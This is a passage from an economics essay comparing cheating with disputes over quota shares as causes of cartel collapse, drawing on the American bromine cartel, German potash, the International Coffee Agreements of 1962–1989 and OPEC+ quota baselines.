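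The survey attributes the low count to successful members investing heavily in preventing cheating, and this explanation makes the problem worse. Levenstein and Suslow add that industries where cheating persists after a formal agreement often cannot sustain a cartel at all. If so, most of the cartels that cheating destroys collapse early and leave few records. American salt producers, for example, made repeated agreements in the nineteenth century that all collapsed within a year or two, but salt is not one of the nineteen industries. Levenstein blamed easy entry for those failures, so not all the missing cases would count as cheating.

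Share disputes are missing from the sample too. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894. Counts of collapses leave out failed talks because they never produced an agreement. Levenstein and Suslow also left out early attempts in their nineteen industries that they could not date. According to *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (2026), a study of Chilean pharmacies, most research on collusion covers how firms carry out and maintain an agreement, and less covers how they reach one. Nobody knows whether the missing cases would add more to the total for cheating or for share disputes.

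The evidence that outsiders were an important cause of collapse is the strongest, because it does not depend on any single sample. Outsiders and substitutes ended between 15% and 41% of the cartels in the older samples, and outsiders ended seven of the thirteen convicted cartels that collapsed for a known reason without antitrust action. The evidence that share disputes ended more cartels than secret cheating did is weaker, because it comes from one sample, in which the difference is about ten episodes. It is most convincing for private cartels that were organised well enough to leave good records, and is weak evidence about those that failed in their first months.

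### The gap for commodity agreements

The survey's count leaves out governments, so it cannot simply be extended to coffee, tin or oil. Eckbo's samples included three coffee episodes that began between 1957 and 1959, and three tin episodes from before the Second World War. Griffin's included seven sugar episodes between 1926 and the early 1980s, as well as episodes in rubber and wheat. But neither researcher separated cheating from disagreement.

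Counting collapses would also be harder for treaties than for private cartels. A treaty usually runs for a fixed number of years and then needs renewal, so it is likely to end in a failed negotiation whatever weakened it beforehand. Suppose exporters have shipped more than their quotas for years and the price has fallen close to the competitive level. When the treaty expires, each may refuse a new quota because it no longer trusts the others to respect theirs. A researcher who recorded only the final event would call this a share dispute, although cheating had already made the agreement worthless. A share dispute can also lead to cheating, because exporters who consider their quotas unfair may start to ignore them long before the treaty comes up for renewal. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what each government shipped, what quota it asked for, and whether the cheating or the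 dispute came first.

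## Disputes over shares in private cartels

A member that disputes its share openly rejects the terms of the agreement, while a cheat pretends to accept them. Either may cut prices, but the disputing member wants the others to notice, while the cheat profits only until they do. The Chicago and Grand Trunk, a Canadian railway, once slashed its rates to protest its allotment in a livestock cartel. Arbitrators sided with the railway, and the dispute ended.

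Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, calls such episodes bargaining price wars. They can also be about the price itself. In 1896 Illinois Steel believed that the American steel rail pool was charging too much and that a lower price would increase sales enough to raise profits. When the pool kept its policy, Illinois Steel publicly cut its own price and forced the others to follow. Demand responded as Illinois Steel had expected.

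### Why members who would all gain fail to agree

Any division inside the bargaining range leaves every member better off than competition, and each period without an agreement costs every member money. They still fail to agree partly because their production costs differ. Suppose that one of the three producers in the earlier example cuts its cost from 10 to 4 per unit. If all three compete, it sells 27 units and earns 729, while each of the other two sells 21 and earns 441. With the old equal quotas of 15 at a price of 55, it would earn 765, only 36 more than under competition, while each of the others would gain 234.

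The low-cost producer will therefore ask for a larger quota. If the members divide the 45 units in proportion to what each would sell under competition, the low-cost producer gets about 17.6 units and gains 169, while the others gain 175 each. It can call this division fair because the gains are nearly equal, but the others can say the same of equal quotas because the members have always had them. No outside authority decides between the two standards, and each member tends to favour the one that suits it.

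The three producers would earn the most in total if the two high-cost ones shut down. The low-cost producer would then sell 48 units at a price of 52 and earn 2,304, about 173 more than all three earn together under the proportional quotas. It could pay the others to stay closed and still earn more than it does under the quotas. But once they had given up their plants, they could not retaliate if it stopped paying, and no court would enforce the payments.

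Cartel members can sometimes do without side payments. Levenstein and Suslow cite Martin Pesendorfer's study of dairies that rigged bids for school milk contracts. Dairies in Florida used side payments, while those in Texas seem to have divided up the market, and both groups came close to the monopoly outcome. Pesendorfer argues that a large cartel with many contracts to distribute loses little without side payments. A cartel with a few large plants has less room to balance its members' shares.

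Members also know their own costs better than they know each other's. A producer with low costs can demand a large share because it would do well even without the cartel, so every producer wants the others to think its costs are low. Rivals therefore have little reason to believe a producer that merely says its costs are low, but a price war can convince them. The producer with a cost of 4 could sell at 9 for months and still make money, while a producer with a cost of 10 would lose money on every sale. Levenstein describes some price wars as signals of low costs. In others, a firm reveals nothing new about its costs but hopes to convince its rivals that it will not settle for its present share. An outsider who sees only the prices cannot tell which motive is behind a price war.

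### Better enforcement leaves more to dispute

How much the members can bargain over depends on how well they can enforce a deal. If the deal is fully binding, each of the three original producers needs only its fallback profit of 506.25 to accept it, which is 25% of the joint profit of 2,025. Their minimum shares add up to 75%, leaving 25% of the joint profit to dispute.

Suppose instead that only the fear of future competition keeps members honest, and that they value next period's profit at 80% of today's. A member with a 25% share would then cheat at once, because it earns no more from the cartel than from competition and has nothing to lose. A member with a quota of q units earns 45q per period if it keeps the agreement. If it cheats, it earns ((45 + q)/2)² for one period and 506.25 in every later one. Keeping the agreement pays if

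45q ≥ 0.2 × ((45 + q)/2)² + 0.8 × 506.25.

This requires a quota of at least 12.7 units, or 28.2% of the total. The three minimum shares now add up to almost 85%, leaving about 15 percentage points. The same calculation for other values gives the following results.

| Value of next period's profit, relative to today's | Smallest share a member will honour | Percentage points left to dispute |
|---|---|---|
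| 57.1% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 60% | 32.6% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 28.2% | 15.3 |
| 90% | 26.5% | 20.5 |
| Promises bind fully | 25% | 25 |

At 57.1%, the lowest value at which the cartel can survive, only an equal split will hold, so members have nothing to argue about. As enforcement improves, they can sustain more unequal splits, and each member has more to gain by pressing for one that favours it. They may still agree, because they also have more deals to choose from.

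### Holding out

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives a separate reason why the conditions that favour enforcement may hinder agreement. He was writing about treaties, but the argument applies to any parties that must agree on a deal before they can enforce it. Patient parties can enforce a deal more easily, because they care about the future cooperation they would lose by cheating. But they are also more willing to hold out for better terms, because they would enjoy those terms for a long time.

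Suppose one of the three producers can accept an equal share now, or hold out and eventually get five percentage points more. An equal share earns it 168.75 per period above its fallback, and the larger share would earn it 270. If it values next period's profit at 80% of today's and is sure of getting the larger share, it gains by holding out for up to two periods without an agreement. At 90%, it gains by holding out for up to four.

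In Fearon's model, neither side can be sure of winning. Two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Both bear a cost for as long as they have no deal, and the first to give in accepts the worse one. A deal z gives one state a benefit of z per year and the other 1 − z. If the two possible deals are x and y, with x the larger, and the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

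(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of having no deal and r is the rate at which both states discount the future. The delay grows as r falls. In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10% a year. The expected delay is then one year, and the chance of a deal within that year is 63%. If r were 5%, the same formula would give a delay of two years and a 39% chance of a deal in the first.

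Patience and quick detection of cheating both make more deals enforceable, but only patience also increases the reward for holding out. A joint sales agency should therefore not lengthen negotiations just by letting the cartel see every sale. It may lengthen them if it makes deals possible that are more unequal, since the model predicts more delay when the two deals are further apart.

Fearon acknowledged that allowing only two possible deals was probably his most restrictive assumption. Cartel members can usually divide a quota in any way they like. In standard models where the parties can propose any division and know each other's position, they typically agree at once, however patient they are. An obvious compromise, such as dividing the quota equally or by last year's sales, may also end the talks quickly.

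Private information can bring the delay back, because a party with a strong fallback may have to prove it by waiting, and waiting proves less when the party loses little by it. But if one side makes all the offers, only the other has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them, some models predict that delay disappears as the loss from waiting shrinks. Fearon notes that models of holding out have fitted data on labour strikes better than models with a smooth series of offers. This gives his approach some support, though the evidence is not from cartels.

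He also pointed out that parties have little reason to negotiate seriously if they expect cheating to ruin any agreement. Researchers can therefore study mostly negotiations where enforcement looked feasible, which makes disagreement over terms seem to be the main obstacle. Counts of cartel collapses may have the same bias, since they leave out cartels that never formed.

Fixed-term contracts should make holding out for a larger share less attractive, since a member that wins one keeps it for only a few years. This advantage disappears if members expect the shares in each contract to become the starting point for negotiating the next.

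### Building capacity to claim a quota

Members often look for a formula to avoid arguing over every share. Capacity is a natural basis because other members can inspect it, but using it rewards members for building plants they do not need.

Suppose each of the three producers has capacity for 22.5 units, the amount it would sell under competition, and the cartel divides its 45 units in proportion to capacity. If one producer adds 7.5 units of capacity, its quota rises from 15 to 18 units and its profit rises by 135 per period. The other two lose 67.5 each. If they then add the same amount of capacity, all three quotas return to 15 units, and half of each producer's capacity is idle.

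The producers may keep building to win larger quotas. If capacity costs 10 per unit each period to maintain, each producer can gain by adding more until all three have capacity for 45 units, enough for any one of them to supply the whole market at the cartel price. Maintenance then costs each producer 450 of its 675 in profit, leaving 225. Each would have had 281.25 left if they had competed with their original plants, so they are worse off than they would have been without the cartel.

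Spare capacity also makes cheating more tempting. A firm with room for only 22.5 units gains 168.75 by cheating for one period, while a firm with room for 30 gains 225. A dispute over shares can thus create a discipline problem that did not exist before.

This result assumes that quotas adjust to any new plant. Members can avoid a race to build capacity by freezing the capacity figures used to set quotas, or by basing quotas on past sales instead. But using past sales gives each member a reason to sell as much as it can before the next negotiation.

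### Bromine, 1885 to 1914

Levenstein studied the American bromine cartel through letters, contracts and internal memoranda, many of them from the Dow Chemical Company, so her account shows what some of the firms thought they were fighting about. The cartel was legal only in a loose sense, because American courts would not enforce such agreements before 1890 and many were illegal afterwards. The bromine firms showed no concern about antitrust law until well into the twentieth century. The German bromine producers were potash mines, several of them owned by German state governments, and their cartel was closely tied to the state-supported potash cartel.

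About a dozen small salt companies near the Ohio River made all of America's bromine in the 1880s. Two large chemical firms, Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman, turned it into potassium bromide, a popular sedative, and distributed it. From 1885 a pool bought the producers' entire output at a set price and sold it to the two distributors. When the pool expired in March 1891, the producers and the distributors could not agree how to divide the profits under a new one.

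The producers tried to improve their position by selling to rival distributors. The price of potassium bromide fell from 33 to 20 cents a pound, and the trade press repeatedly reported settlements that had not happened. In October 1892, after more than a year and a half of fighting, the firms returned to much the same arrangement. W. R. Shields, who had once owned a bromine plant, contracted to buy every producer's output for five years and resell it to the same two distributors. The price averaged about 41 cents during his pool, compared with 25 cents between the two pools.

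Herbert Dow's Midland Chemical Company, a newcomer with a cheaper process, agreed to limit its bromine output and sell only to the two distributors. Its quota rose from 150,000 to 200,000 pounds a year between 1894 and 1896, but it could produce more than 350,000. Midland considered ending its cooperation when the contracts came up for renewal. It signed for another five years at 200,000 pounds because it believed the distributors had stored 800,000 pounds of bromine, which they threatened to sell if it refused. Shields showed a Midland representative his books as evidence of the stockpile. Midland's spare capacity gave it a reason to demand a larger quota, but the stockpile made leaving the agreement too unattractive for the demand to succeed.

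The distributors had considered the cheaper option of buying everything from Midland, but they did not want to depend on a single supplier. The Ohio River firms would also have kept producing, and someone else might have bought their bromine and exported it, upsetting the distributors' agreement with the Germans to stay out of each other's markets.

Dow's company, which had never joined the pool, stopped cooperating with it in 1902 and made its own agreement with the Germans. Dow's company would not sell potassium bromide in Europe, and the Germans would not sell it in the United States. The company soon began exporting to Europe in secret. The Germans discovered this and cut their European price to 27 cents, believing that Dow's costs were about 25 cents. When the company's exports kept growing, the Germans offered bromide in New York in 1905 for 15 cents, half the market price, despite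 an import duty of 7 cents.

Dow stopped selling at home, stored his bromide and sold more in Europe, where prices were still higher. The company's wealthy president assured him that money would not be a problem. Levenstein argues that patience helped the bromine firms collude, but it also helped Dow's company keep fighting for almost four years.

During the talks, Dow learned that the Germans followed what he called "a species of Queensbury rules". A firm that won a share of the market in a fight could keep that share under a truce. Each sale during the price war therefore strengthened a firm's claim to a future quota, so both sides had a reason to cut prices further. The price eventually fell to 13 cents.

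Dow and the German producers settled in November 1908, after his representatives had made three trips across the Atlantic. The Germans left North America, and Dow left Europe in return for up to $32,000 a year. In 1909 he also accepted a guaranteed third of sales in most of the rest of the world. These were better terms than in 1902, when he had promised to stay out of Europe without payment. By selling at low prices for years, his company had convinced its rivals that its costs were low. The German payment depended on the price of bromide, which gave Dow another reason to keep the price up.

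Levenstein identified six price wars in these years and attributed each to a main cause. She distinguished wars over the terms of the agreement from wars that arose because firms could not tell whether others were keeping to it.

| Price war | What set it off | Main cause, according to Levenstein | Length in weeks | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | Germans undercut the Americans to drive them out of Europe | Bargaining | 22 | 6% |
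| 1888 | Germans suspected American exports to Europe | Monitoring | 12 | 4% |
| 1891–92 | The pool expired | Bargaining | 82 | 39% |
| 1902 | Dow signed up rival distributors | Monitoring | 6 | 43% |
| 1903 | The old distributors refused to follow Dow's price increase | Bargaining | 21 | 0% |
| 1905–08 | Germans retaliated against Dow's sales in Europe | Bargaining | 201 | 57% |

Bargaining wars took up 326 of the 344 weeks. Levenstein concludes that monitoring problems caused only short and mild wars. These wars were certainly short, but it is less clear that they were milder, because the price fell further in 1902 than in 1891–92.

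The last war is also hard to classify. Levenstein treats it as bargaining because the firms were openly fighting over the terms of their next agreement, but it began with Dow's secret exports. If it is counted as cheating instead, cheating and poor monitoring account for 219 of the 344 weeks, or 64%. The war of 1891–92 is the better example of a share dispute because the old contracts had expired, leaving no agreement to cheat on.

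The timing of the price wars cannot show whether firms were bargaining or punishing suspected cheating. In *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, Levenstein (1997) tested whether the timing fitted a model of punishment and could not reject that model. But with only six wars, the test could not rule out other explanations either. The evidence for bargaining comes from the letters and the firms' public announcements.

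After 1908 the two sides found cheaper ways than price wars to deal with suspected violations. When bromide turned up on the wrong continent, they used chemical analysis to work out who had made it, and they settled violations with payments between bank accounts. Their contract allowed price wars as punishment, but they never used them. The agreement lasted until the First World War.

### German potash before 1910

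The potash mines, which sold through a joint sales agency, had less trouble with cheating. Levenstein and Suslow record none in the industry, though they do record bargaining problems. The cartel's members cooperated only for short periods at first, but later kept agreements for longer. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that cartels with this kind of history learned from their early failures which forms of organisation worked.

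As new potash mines opened, the cartel's members invited their owners to join, without a break in cooperative pricing. This avoided price wars, but each new member needed a quota. Unless sales grew fast enough, every admission reduced what the existing members could sell. The policy also gave investors a reason to open mines that the market did not need, because each mine came with a claim to a quota. A joint sales agency could not solve this problem because it controlled how members sold their potash, not how many mines had a claim to a share.

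Levenstein and Suslow classify the potash industry's problems over its whole history, including the years after a 1910 law made quotas compulsory. Their record shows that potash producers quarrelled over terms without cheating. Because it covers the whole history together, it does not show how many of the breakdowns before 1910 were due to quotas.

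## Coffee export quotas, 1962 to 1989

The International Coffee Agreements of 1962, 1968, 1976 and 1983 gave each exporting country a quota, and importing countries agreed to turn away coffee that exceeded it. Coffee exporters could therefore rely on customs officers in importing countries, whereas private cartels had to police their own members. Pieterse and Silvis (1988), in *The world coffee market and the international coffee agreement*, called this arrangement a "consumer-supported producers' cartel". By then the agreement had fifty exporting and twenty-five importing members, which together accounted for 99% of the world's coffee production and about 85% of its consumption.

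The United States, which bought more than half of the world's coffee imports in 1960, joined the coffee agreement mainly for political reasons. *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 1995) reports that the Kennedy administration feared economic failure in Latin America would spread communism. American coffee companies supported the treaty because they worried about losing their supplies. The largest roasters may also have had a commercial motive. *The Rise and Decline of Rent-Seeking Activity in the Brazilian Coffee Sector* (Jarvis, 2005) cites Robert Bates's *Open-Economy Politics* (1997), which found that these firms had just negotiated discounts from Brazil and Colombia. A treaty that held exporters to a common price would help the roasters keep that advantage over their competitors.

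Exporters could raise the price of coffee about 10% by withholding 2% of the supply, because a price increase of that size reduces consumption by only about 2%. Growers could not quickly produce more in response to higher prices, because a new tree takes three to five years to bear fruit.

### How the quotas worked

Before each coffee year began in October, the members set a total for exports to importing members and divided it into national quotas. They then adjusted the quotas as the price moved. Under the 1976 agreement, the target range was $1.20 to $1.40 a pound, with adjustments planned at five prices between $1.15 and $1.50. The price used was an average for robusta (a cheaper bean) and "other milds" (the arabica beans of Central America). If it rose far enough, the quotas lapsed until it fell again. Quotas were in force from 1963 to 1972, from October 1980 to February 1986, and from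 October 1987 to July 1989.

The 1962 agreement had no such price range, so the members had to negotiate every change. Exporters and importers each had 1,000 votes. Every country received five, and the rest were divided among exporters in proportion to their quotas and among importers in proportion to their recent purchases. With fifty exporters, a country holding 30% of the quotas would have about 230 votes. Changing the annual quotas required a two-thirds majority. If the two groups voted separately, that country would need only about 104 more votes to block a change, so having a large quota made it easier to keep. The United States had 30% of the importers' votes in the early 1980s, according to the Senate Finance Committee, and needed even fewer additional votes. Bates and Lien, in *Political Power in the International Coffee Organization*, therefore studied the quotas as the outcome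 of voting rather than of market forces.

Each shipment from an exporting member needed a certificate of origin, which customs officers in the importing country checked. This was a stronger safeguard than most private cartels had, since an exporter could not sell above its quota in the best markets without evading a foreign government's checks. But the International Coffee Organization, which ran the agreement, did not require importers to refuse uncertified coffee until October 1964. Some exporters then used invalid certificates, arguing that the treaty did not say the certificates had to be valid. Others sent coffee to countries that the quotas did not cover, and traders redirected this "tourist coffee", as it was known in the trade, to the United States and other regulated markets.

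Brazil and other large producers repeatedly shipped less than their quotas under the 1968 agreement. Importers complained about this too, because it made coffee scarcer than the members had agreed. The 1976 agreement therefore let the organization reassign any shortfall to other exporters.

### Dividing the quotas

The 1962 quotas followed each country's past share of world exports. This protected Brazil and Colombia but left African producers little room to grow. When frost and fire cut Brazil's exports in 1963, African governments asked for larger quotas to fill the gap, and the International Coffee Organization refused. Those governments later cited their small quotas to justify evading the export controls. Resentment over shares therefore contributed to the cheating, at least among African producers.

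Disagreement over quotas had stopped the system once before 1989. After the dollar lost value in 1971, most exporters wanted to sell more coffee to make up for lost income, and they could not agree on quotas for 1972–73. The members let the quotas lapse and did not use them again until 1980.

The 1976 agreement was meant to make the division of the total quota more flexible. At least 70% of the total was divided by fixed shares, and up to 30% was divided in proportion to the coffee each country had in storage. Under a 70/30 split, a country with 10% of the fixed part and 20% of the stocks would receive 13% of the total. American officials expected the formula to reduce Brazil's share from 38% to perhaps 31%. By 1986 Brazil's quota was 30% of the total, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), which gave the original share as nearly 33%. But the formula rewarded countries for growing coffee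 they could not sell, much as a private cartel that bases quotas on capacity rewards members for building idle plants.

A country's past exports also affected its quota. In 1979, while Brazil was negotiating its next quota, it wanted to ship at least as much as Colombia's 11 million bags (a bag holds 60 kilograms), so it offered to compensate foreign buyers if the price fell while their coffee was on its way. The price then dropped sharply, and Brazil paid buyers $1.3 billion in 1980 and $2.0 billion in 1981, more than it collected in coffee export taxes in those years.

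*Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System* (Akiyama and Varangis, 1989) used a model of the coffee market to estimate which countries gained from the quotas. It compared each country's export revenue with and without quotas, for 1981–85 and in a projection for 1990–2000. The table gives the results for six countries, with Pieterse and Silvis's figures for how much each depended on coffee. The first column comes from the projection with quotas and is only a rough guide to the size of each country's quota.

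| Country | Share of all exporters' coffee revenue | Gain from quotas, 1981–85 | Projected gain, 1990–2000 | Coffee as a share of the country's exports, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 28% | 2.4% | 7.1% | 10.3% |
| Colombia | 17% | 1.9% | 9.9% | 50.9% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 6% | 1.8% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| Indonesia | 5% | −7.8% | −39.0% | 2.9% |
| El Salvador | 3% | 2.1% | 20.0% | 73.0% |
| Costa Rica | 3% | −5.5% | −14.3% | 33.5% |

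Given their quotas, Indonesia and Costa Rica seemed better off without the agreement, because they could grow coffee cheaply and would have made up for a lower price by selling much more. The revenue they gave up overstates their loss, however, because growing the extra coffee would have cost money. The quotas also made prices steadier, and *The Impact of the International Coffee Agreement on Producing Countries* (Akiyama and Varangis 1990) found that most small exporters gained from the lower risk.

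The projected gain for all exporters together was 3.3%, or $2.7 billion over eleven years. The winners could have compensated the losers with money or part of their quotas and still gained. But the joint gain was small compared with what some countries had at stake, since Indonesia alone stood to lose $1.8 billion in revenue. Brazil and Indonesia also earned most of their foreign income from goods other than coffee, so they could withstand a breakdown better than Colombia or El Salvador.

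### Cheap coffee for non-members

The quotas limited only exports to importing members. The Soviet Union, most of Eastern Europe and nearly all developing countries were outside the system, and some exporters with large stocks reportedly sold to them at discounts of up to 50%. The quotas had helped to create those stocks. Akiyama and Varangis estimated that producing countries had 33 million bags in storage at the end of 1985 and would have had 22 million if there had been no quotas since 1981.

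Suppose coffee sells for $1.20 a pound in member countries and 60 cents elsewhere. An exporter that has filled its quota can earn 60 cents a pound on its surplus instead of paying to store it. A trader who buys that coffee and smuggles it into a member country can double his money, before freight and other costs. Importers that obey the rules then have to compete with firms that paid half as much.

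Exporters could legally sell to non-members. The 1962 agreement even exempted countries where people drank little coffee, in the hope that lower prices would win new customers there. According to Jarvis, however, exporters were technically supposed to charge non-members the same price as members, so discounts broke a rule. The size of a particular discount was hard to establish because much of the trade was barter and there were no reliable price records. But the practice was widely known, and the organization tried to penalise the exporters, with little success.

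The discounts are therefore a poor example of secret cheating. A better example is the use of false papers by exporters or traders to bring the coffee back into member countries. The more basic fault was in the rules, which encouraged countries to accumulate coffee and then left them a large market where customs officers had no reason to enforce the agreed price.

The penalties for exceeding a quota were also mild. A country that oversold by 100,000 bags was supposed to lose 110,000 from its later quotas, so the punishment was only 10,000 bags. After a third offence, a country could lose its votes or its membership. Foli writes that the organization failed to impose even these penalties under the 1983 agreement.

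### Who kept the gains

Economists disagree widely about how much exporters gained from the quotas. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimated that the agreement raised the coffee price 75% above the competitive level and transferred about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. In Akiyama and Varangis's model, exporters as a group would have earned about 0.5% more in 1981–85 without quotas.

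Much of the gap comes from what each study compares the quotas with. Igami compares them with a standard model of competition in which each exporter chooses its own output. Akiyama and Varangis instead use a model that follows plantings and stocks from year to year. In that model, the quotas also lower prices later, because exporters released their stored coffee once the quotas lapsed in 1986. If their estimate is closer to the truth, exporters had much less reason to save the agreement in 1989 than Igami's figure suggests.

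The right to sell under the quota was valuable within exporting countries because member countries paid more for coffee than others. Jarvis estimated that this difference was worth about $635 million a year to Brazil between 1981 and 1988. Foreign importers received 48% of it, the federal government 35% and Brazilian export firms about 13%. Growers received essentially none.

Importers did so well because Brazil refunded part of its export tax to them. It began the refunds in 1965 to win larger orders from a few big roasters, and later extended them to all importers. Once the quota was full, a refund could not increase sales to member countries. *How Brazil Transferred Billions to Foreign Coffee Importers* puts the total refunded by 1988 at $8 billion. Jarvis calculated that importers kept about half of the $6 billion paid from 1980 onwards, and that Brazil recovered the other half because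 the refunds led importers to bid up the price of its coffee.

Indonesia may have lost its entire gain from the quotas to rent seeking. *Rent Seeking and International Commodity Agreements* (Bohman, Jarvis and Barichello, 1996) found that exporters lobbied for larger allocations and officials sought payments for granting them. The officials' demands also forced firms to sell in a hurry, which lowered the price Indonesia received. According to Jarvis, the study put the total losses above any estimate of what Indonesia could have gained from the agreement.

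These findings help explain why the end of the quotas hurt Brazilian growers less than the fall in price suggests. Their share of coffee export revenue rose from about 50% in the early 1980s to about 80% after 1989. At those shares, a grower would have received about 58 cents a pound when the export price was $1.15 and 56 cents when it was 70 cents. The government had more to lose, because in the late 1980s it stopped paying refunds and began to auction export rights, which raised about $460 million before the quotas ended.

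### The talks of 1986 to 1989

The dispute that ended the quotas began while they were suspended. A drought in Brazil pushed the price above the target range, and the quotas lapsed in February 1986. Members had to agree on shares before they could restore the quotas, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that most of them wanted more. In April Brazil's representative told the organization's council that countries asking for larger quotas would be unable to fill them once Brazil's harvests recovered. Brazil would not accept a reduction, while the United States wanted to spread the quotas more evenly.

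Prices fell steadily from the spring of 1986, but the members did not restore the quotas until October 1987. During the negotiations, importing countries asked for "objective criteria", such as average exports and stocks, to replace private bargaining among exporters. Jorio Dauster, who negotiated for Brazil, replied that different objective criteria would produce different shares, according to a 1987 newswire report archived on MetaCPAN, a software site. A formula based on exports would give larger shares to countries that had sold a lot, while one based on stocks would favour countries that held a lot of unsold coffee.

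The 1983 agreement was due to expire in September 1989. From early 1988 the American coffee industry demanded that any new agreement address both the discounted sales and the rigid supply of different beans, and it preferred free trade to an agreement that did not. The American government was somewhat more flexible, but in February 1989 Akiyama and Varangis described criticism from importing countries as intense and thought the outcome uncertain.

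Negotiations broke down in July over proposals to end the discounted sales, according to *The International Coffee Agreement* (Bohman and Jarvis, 1990), so the quotas ended almost three months before the treaty was due to expire. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico released large amounts of coffee, and the New York price of Brazilian arabica fell from $1.15 a pound in June to 78 cents in July. It averaged about 70 cents over the next four years. Igami attributed four-fifths of the later fall in coffee prices to the end of the agreement.

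### Why the talks failed

An obvious explanation for the breakdown is that Brazil refused to give up any of its share while demand was moving towards milder coffees that other countries grew. According to Foli, American shoppers spent about $675 million on gourmet coffee in 1989, more than three times as much as in 1983. Climate largely determines which beans a country can grow, so fixed national quotas also fixed the mix of beans. American importers complained that they could not buy enough of the better beans. Global Coffee Report's *Information central* quotes the German trading firm Bernhard Rothfos as saying in July 1989 that the agreement had failed because it could not adapt to the market.

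Gourmet coffee was still only a little over a tenth of American coffee sales. The 1983 agreement allowed members to set separate price ranges for different kinds of coffee and adjust quotas accordingly. Members did not agree on how to do this and kept the single average price, partly because importers feared that the Brazilian and Colombian authorities would manipulate the prices of their own beans.

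Brazil's stubbornness alone cannot explain the timing either. Brazil had refused to give way in 1986, but the members still restored the quotas in 1987, when they only had to restart a system already in the treaty. In 1989 they needed a new treaty, and the importers would not sign one that did nothing about the discounted sales.

Importers wanted to end the discounted sales to non-member countries, but this would have required a quota on exports to every country. Exporters would then have had to divide the non-member market as well and decide who would sell less. Bohman and Jarvis calculated that many exporters would lose from such a reform unless they received a large share of the new quotas.

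The United States had not abandoned the idea of quotas in 1989, though a less anxious government may have bargained harder than it would have in 1962. Fear of communism had brought it into the agreement, so it could plausibly have lost interest as the Cold War faded. But the dates do not fit this explanation well, because the quotas collapsed four months before the Berlin Wall fell. In December 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Bush's Pitch to Ease Coffee Nerves* reported that President Bush had personally committed himself to reviving the agreement in revised form.

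Viet Nam exported too little coffee in 1989 to be a convincing cause of the collapse, though the World Bank says its emergence as a major exporter undermined the system and led to it. According to Akiyama and Varangis, exporting members supplied more than 95% of the world's coffee exports. If Viet Nam was outside the agreement, it and all other nonmembers together supplied less than 5%. Akiyama and Varangis's model covers thirty-one exporting countries and regions, including producers as small as Burundi, but has no separate entry for Viet Nam. Viet Nam's great expansion came in the 1990s. *Weltagrarbericht's Influence of Trade Regimes and Agreements on AKST* also blames production outside the quota system, naming India along with Viet Nam, but India was an exporting member.

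Growth in members' export capacity was a more serious problem. Indonesia and other low-cost members could have sold far more than their quotas allowed, while Brazil's falling share of production and stocks made its large quota harder to defend. The most convincing explanation is therefore that the agreement collapsed over an open dispute about quota shares, which became a crisis when importers demanded an end to discounted sales. Breaches of the rules made the dispute worse, but most of them were known by 1989.

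### Attempts to restore the quotas

After the collapse, American officials said they would accept only a universal quota, covering sales to both members and non-members, with a separate price mechanism for each type of bean. This required exporters to settle the same questions they had failed to settle in 1989. The American coffee industry continued to argue for a free market and had strong support from some members of Congress. In early 1990, Brazil also abolished the institute that ran its coffee policy.

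Governments had lost confidence in commodity agreements too. Gilbert, in *International commodity control* (1995), argues that after the tin agreement collapsed in 1985, producers became less willing to solve problems in the remaining agreements. Importing governments increasingly suspected that the agreements benefited nobody. Vaughan (1993), in *Commodities*, objected that price supports were badly targeted even as aid, because some of the money went to wealthy plantation owners.

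In September 1993 the United States announced that it was leaving the International Coffee Organization because it did not "have the support at home" to stay. The loss of American support explains the failure to revive the quotas better than it explains their collapse in 1989.

Exporters then tried to limit supply without the importers' help, as Pieterse and Silvis had predicted. In July 1993, Brazil, Colombia and the Central American countries agreed to hold back 20% of their exports from October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Latin Americans Try to Raise Coffee Prices* (1993). In September, twenty-eight countries that grew nearly 90% of the world's coffee formed an association to run such a scheme. The price rose from less than 70 cents a pound in October 1993 to more than a dollar in May 1994. But importing countries no longer checked what each exporter shipped, and one market analyst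 called the scheme "an honesty plan".

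## OPEC quotas, overproduction and departures

OPEC's members set their own quotas, and no importing country has ever checked their cargoes the way customs officers checked coffee. Since December 2016, they have set quotas jointly with Russia and several other producers in a wider group called OPEC+. Levenstein and Suslow left state-run cartels out of their survey, so OPEC is a separate test of whether disputes over shares damage cartels more than overproduction does.

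### How OPEC+ sets and checks quotas

Ministers set each country's production quota by applying an agreed percentage cut to its baseline. With a 10% cut, a country whose baseline is 5 million barrels a day may produce 4.5 million. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) points out that a higher baseline means a higher quota at the same percentage cut, even if the country produces no more oil that day. Members therefore argue about baselines as well as cuts.

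In November 2025 Opec+ ministers agreed to set production baselines for 2027 and later according to each country's maximum sustainable capacity. This is the most a country could produce within 90 days and then sustain for a year, including planned maintenance. According to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), an American consultancy would assess most members and another firm Russia and Venezuela. The Saudi energy minister said the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning their oil fields. Private cartels that based quotas on capacity gave their members the same reason to add capacity.

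OPEC measures output using estimates from outside organisations, which it calls secondary sources. One of them is Argus Media, which reports on energy markets. Iran's capacity figure for 2027 was to come entirely from these estimates, averaged over August to October 2026. Those turned out to be months of war, and wartime output is a poor guide to a country's capacity.

A member that exceeds its target is supposed to produce less than its target later. It submits a schedule for these cuts to OPEC's secretariat, which publishes it. If a country exceeds its target by 100,000 barrels a day for three months, OPEC adds up the monthly figures and records an excess of 300,000. The country could offset this by staying 50,000 barrels a day below its target for six months. It doesn't pay the other members, so they benefit only if the later cut raises the price.

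### Two years of overproduction

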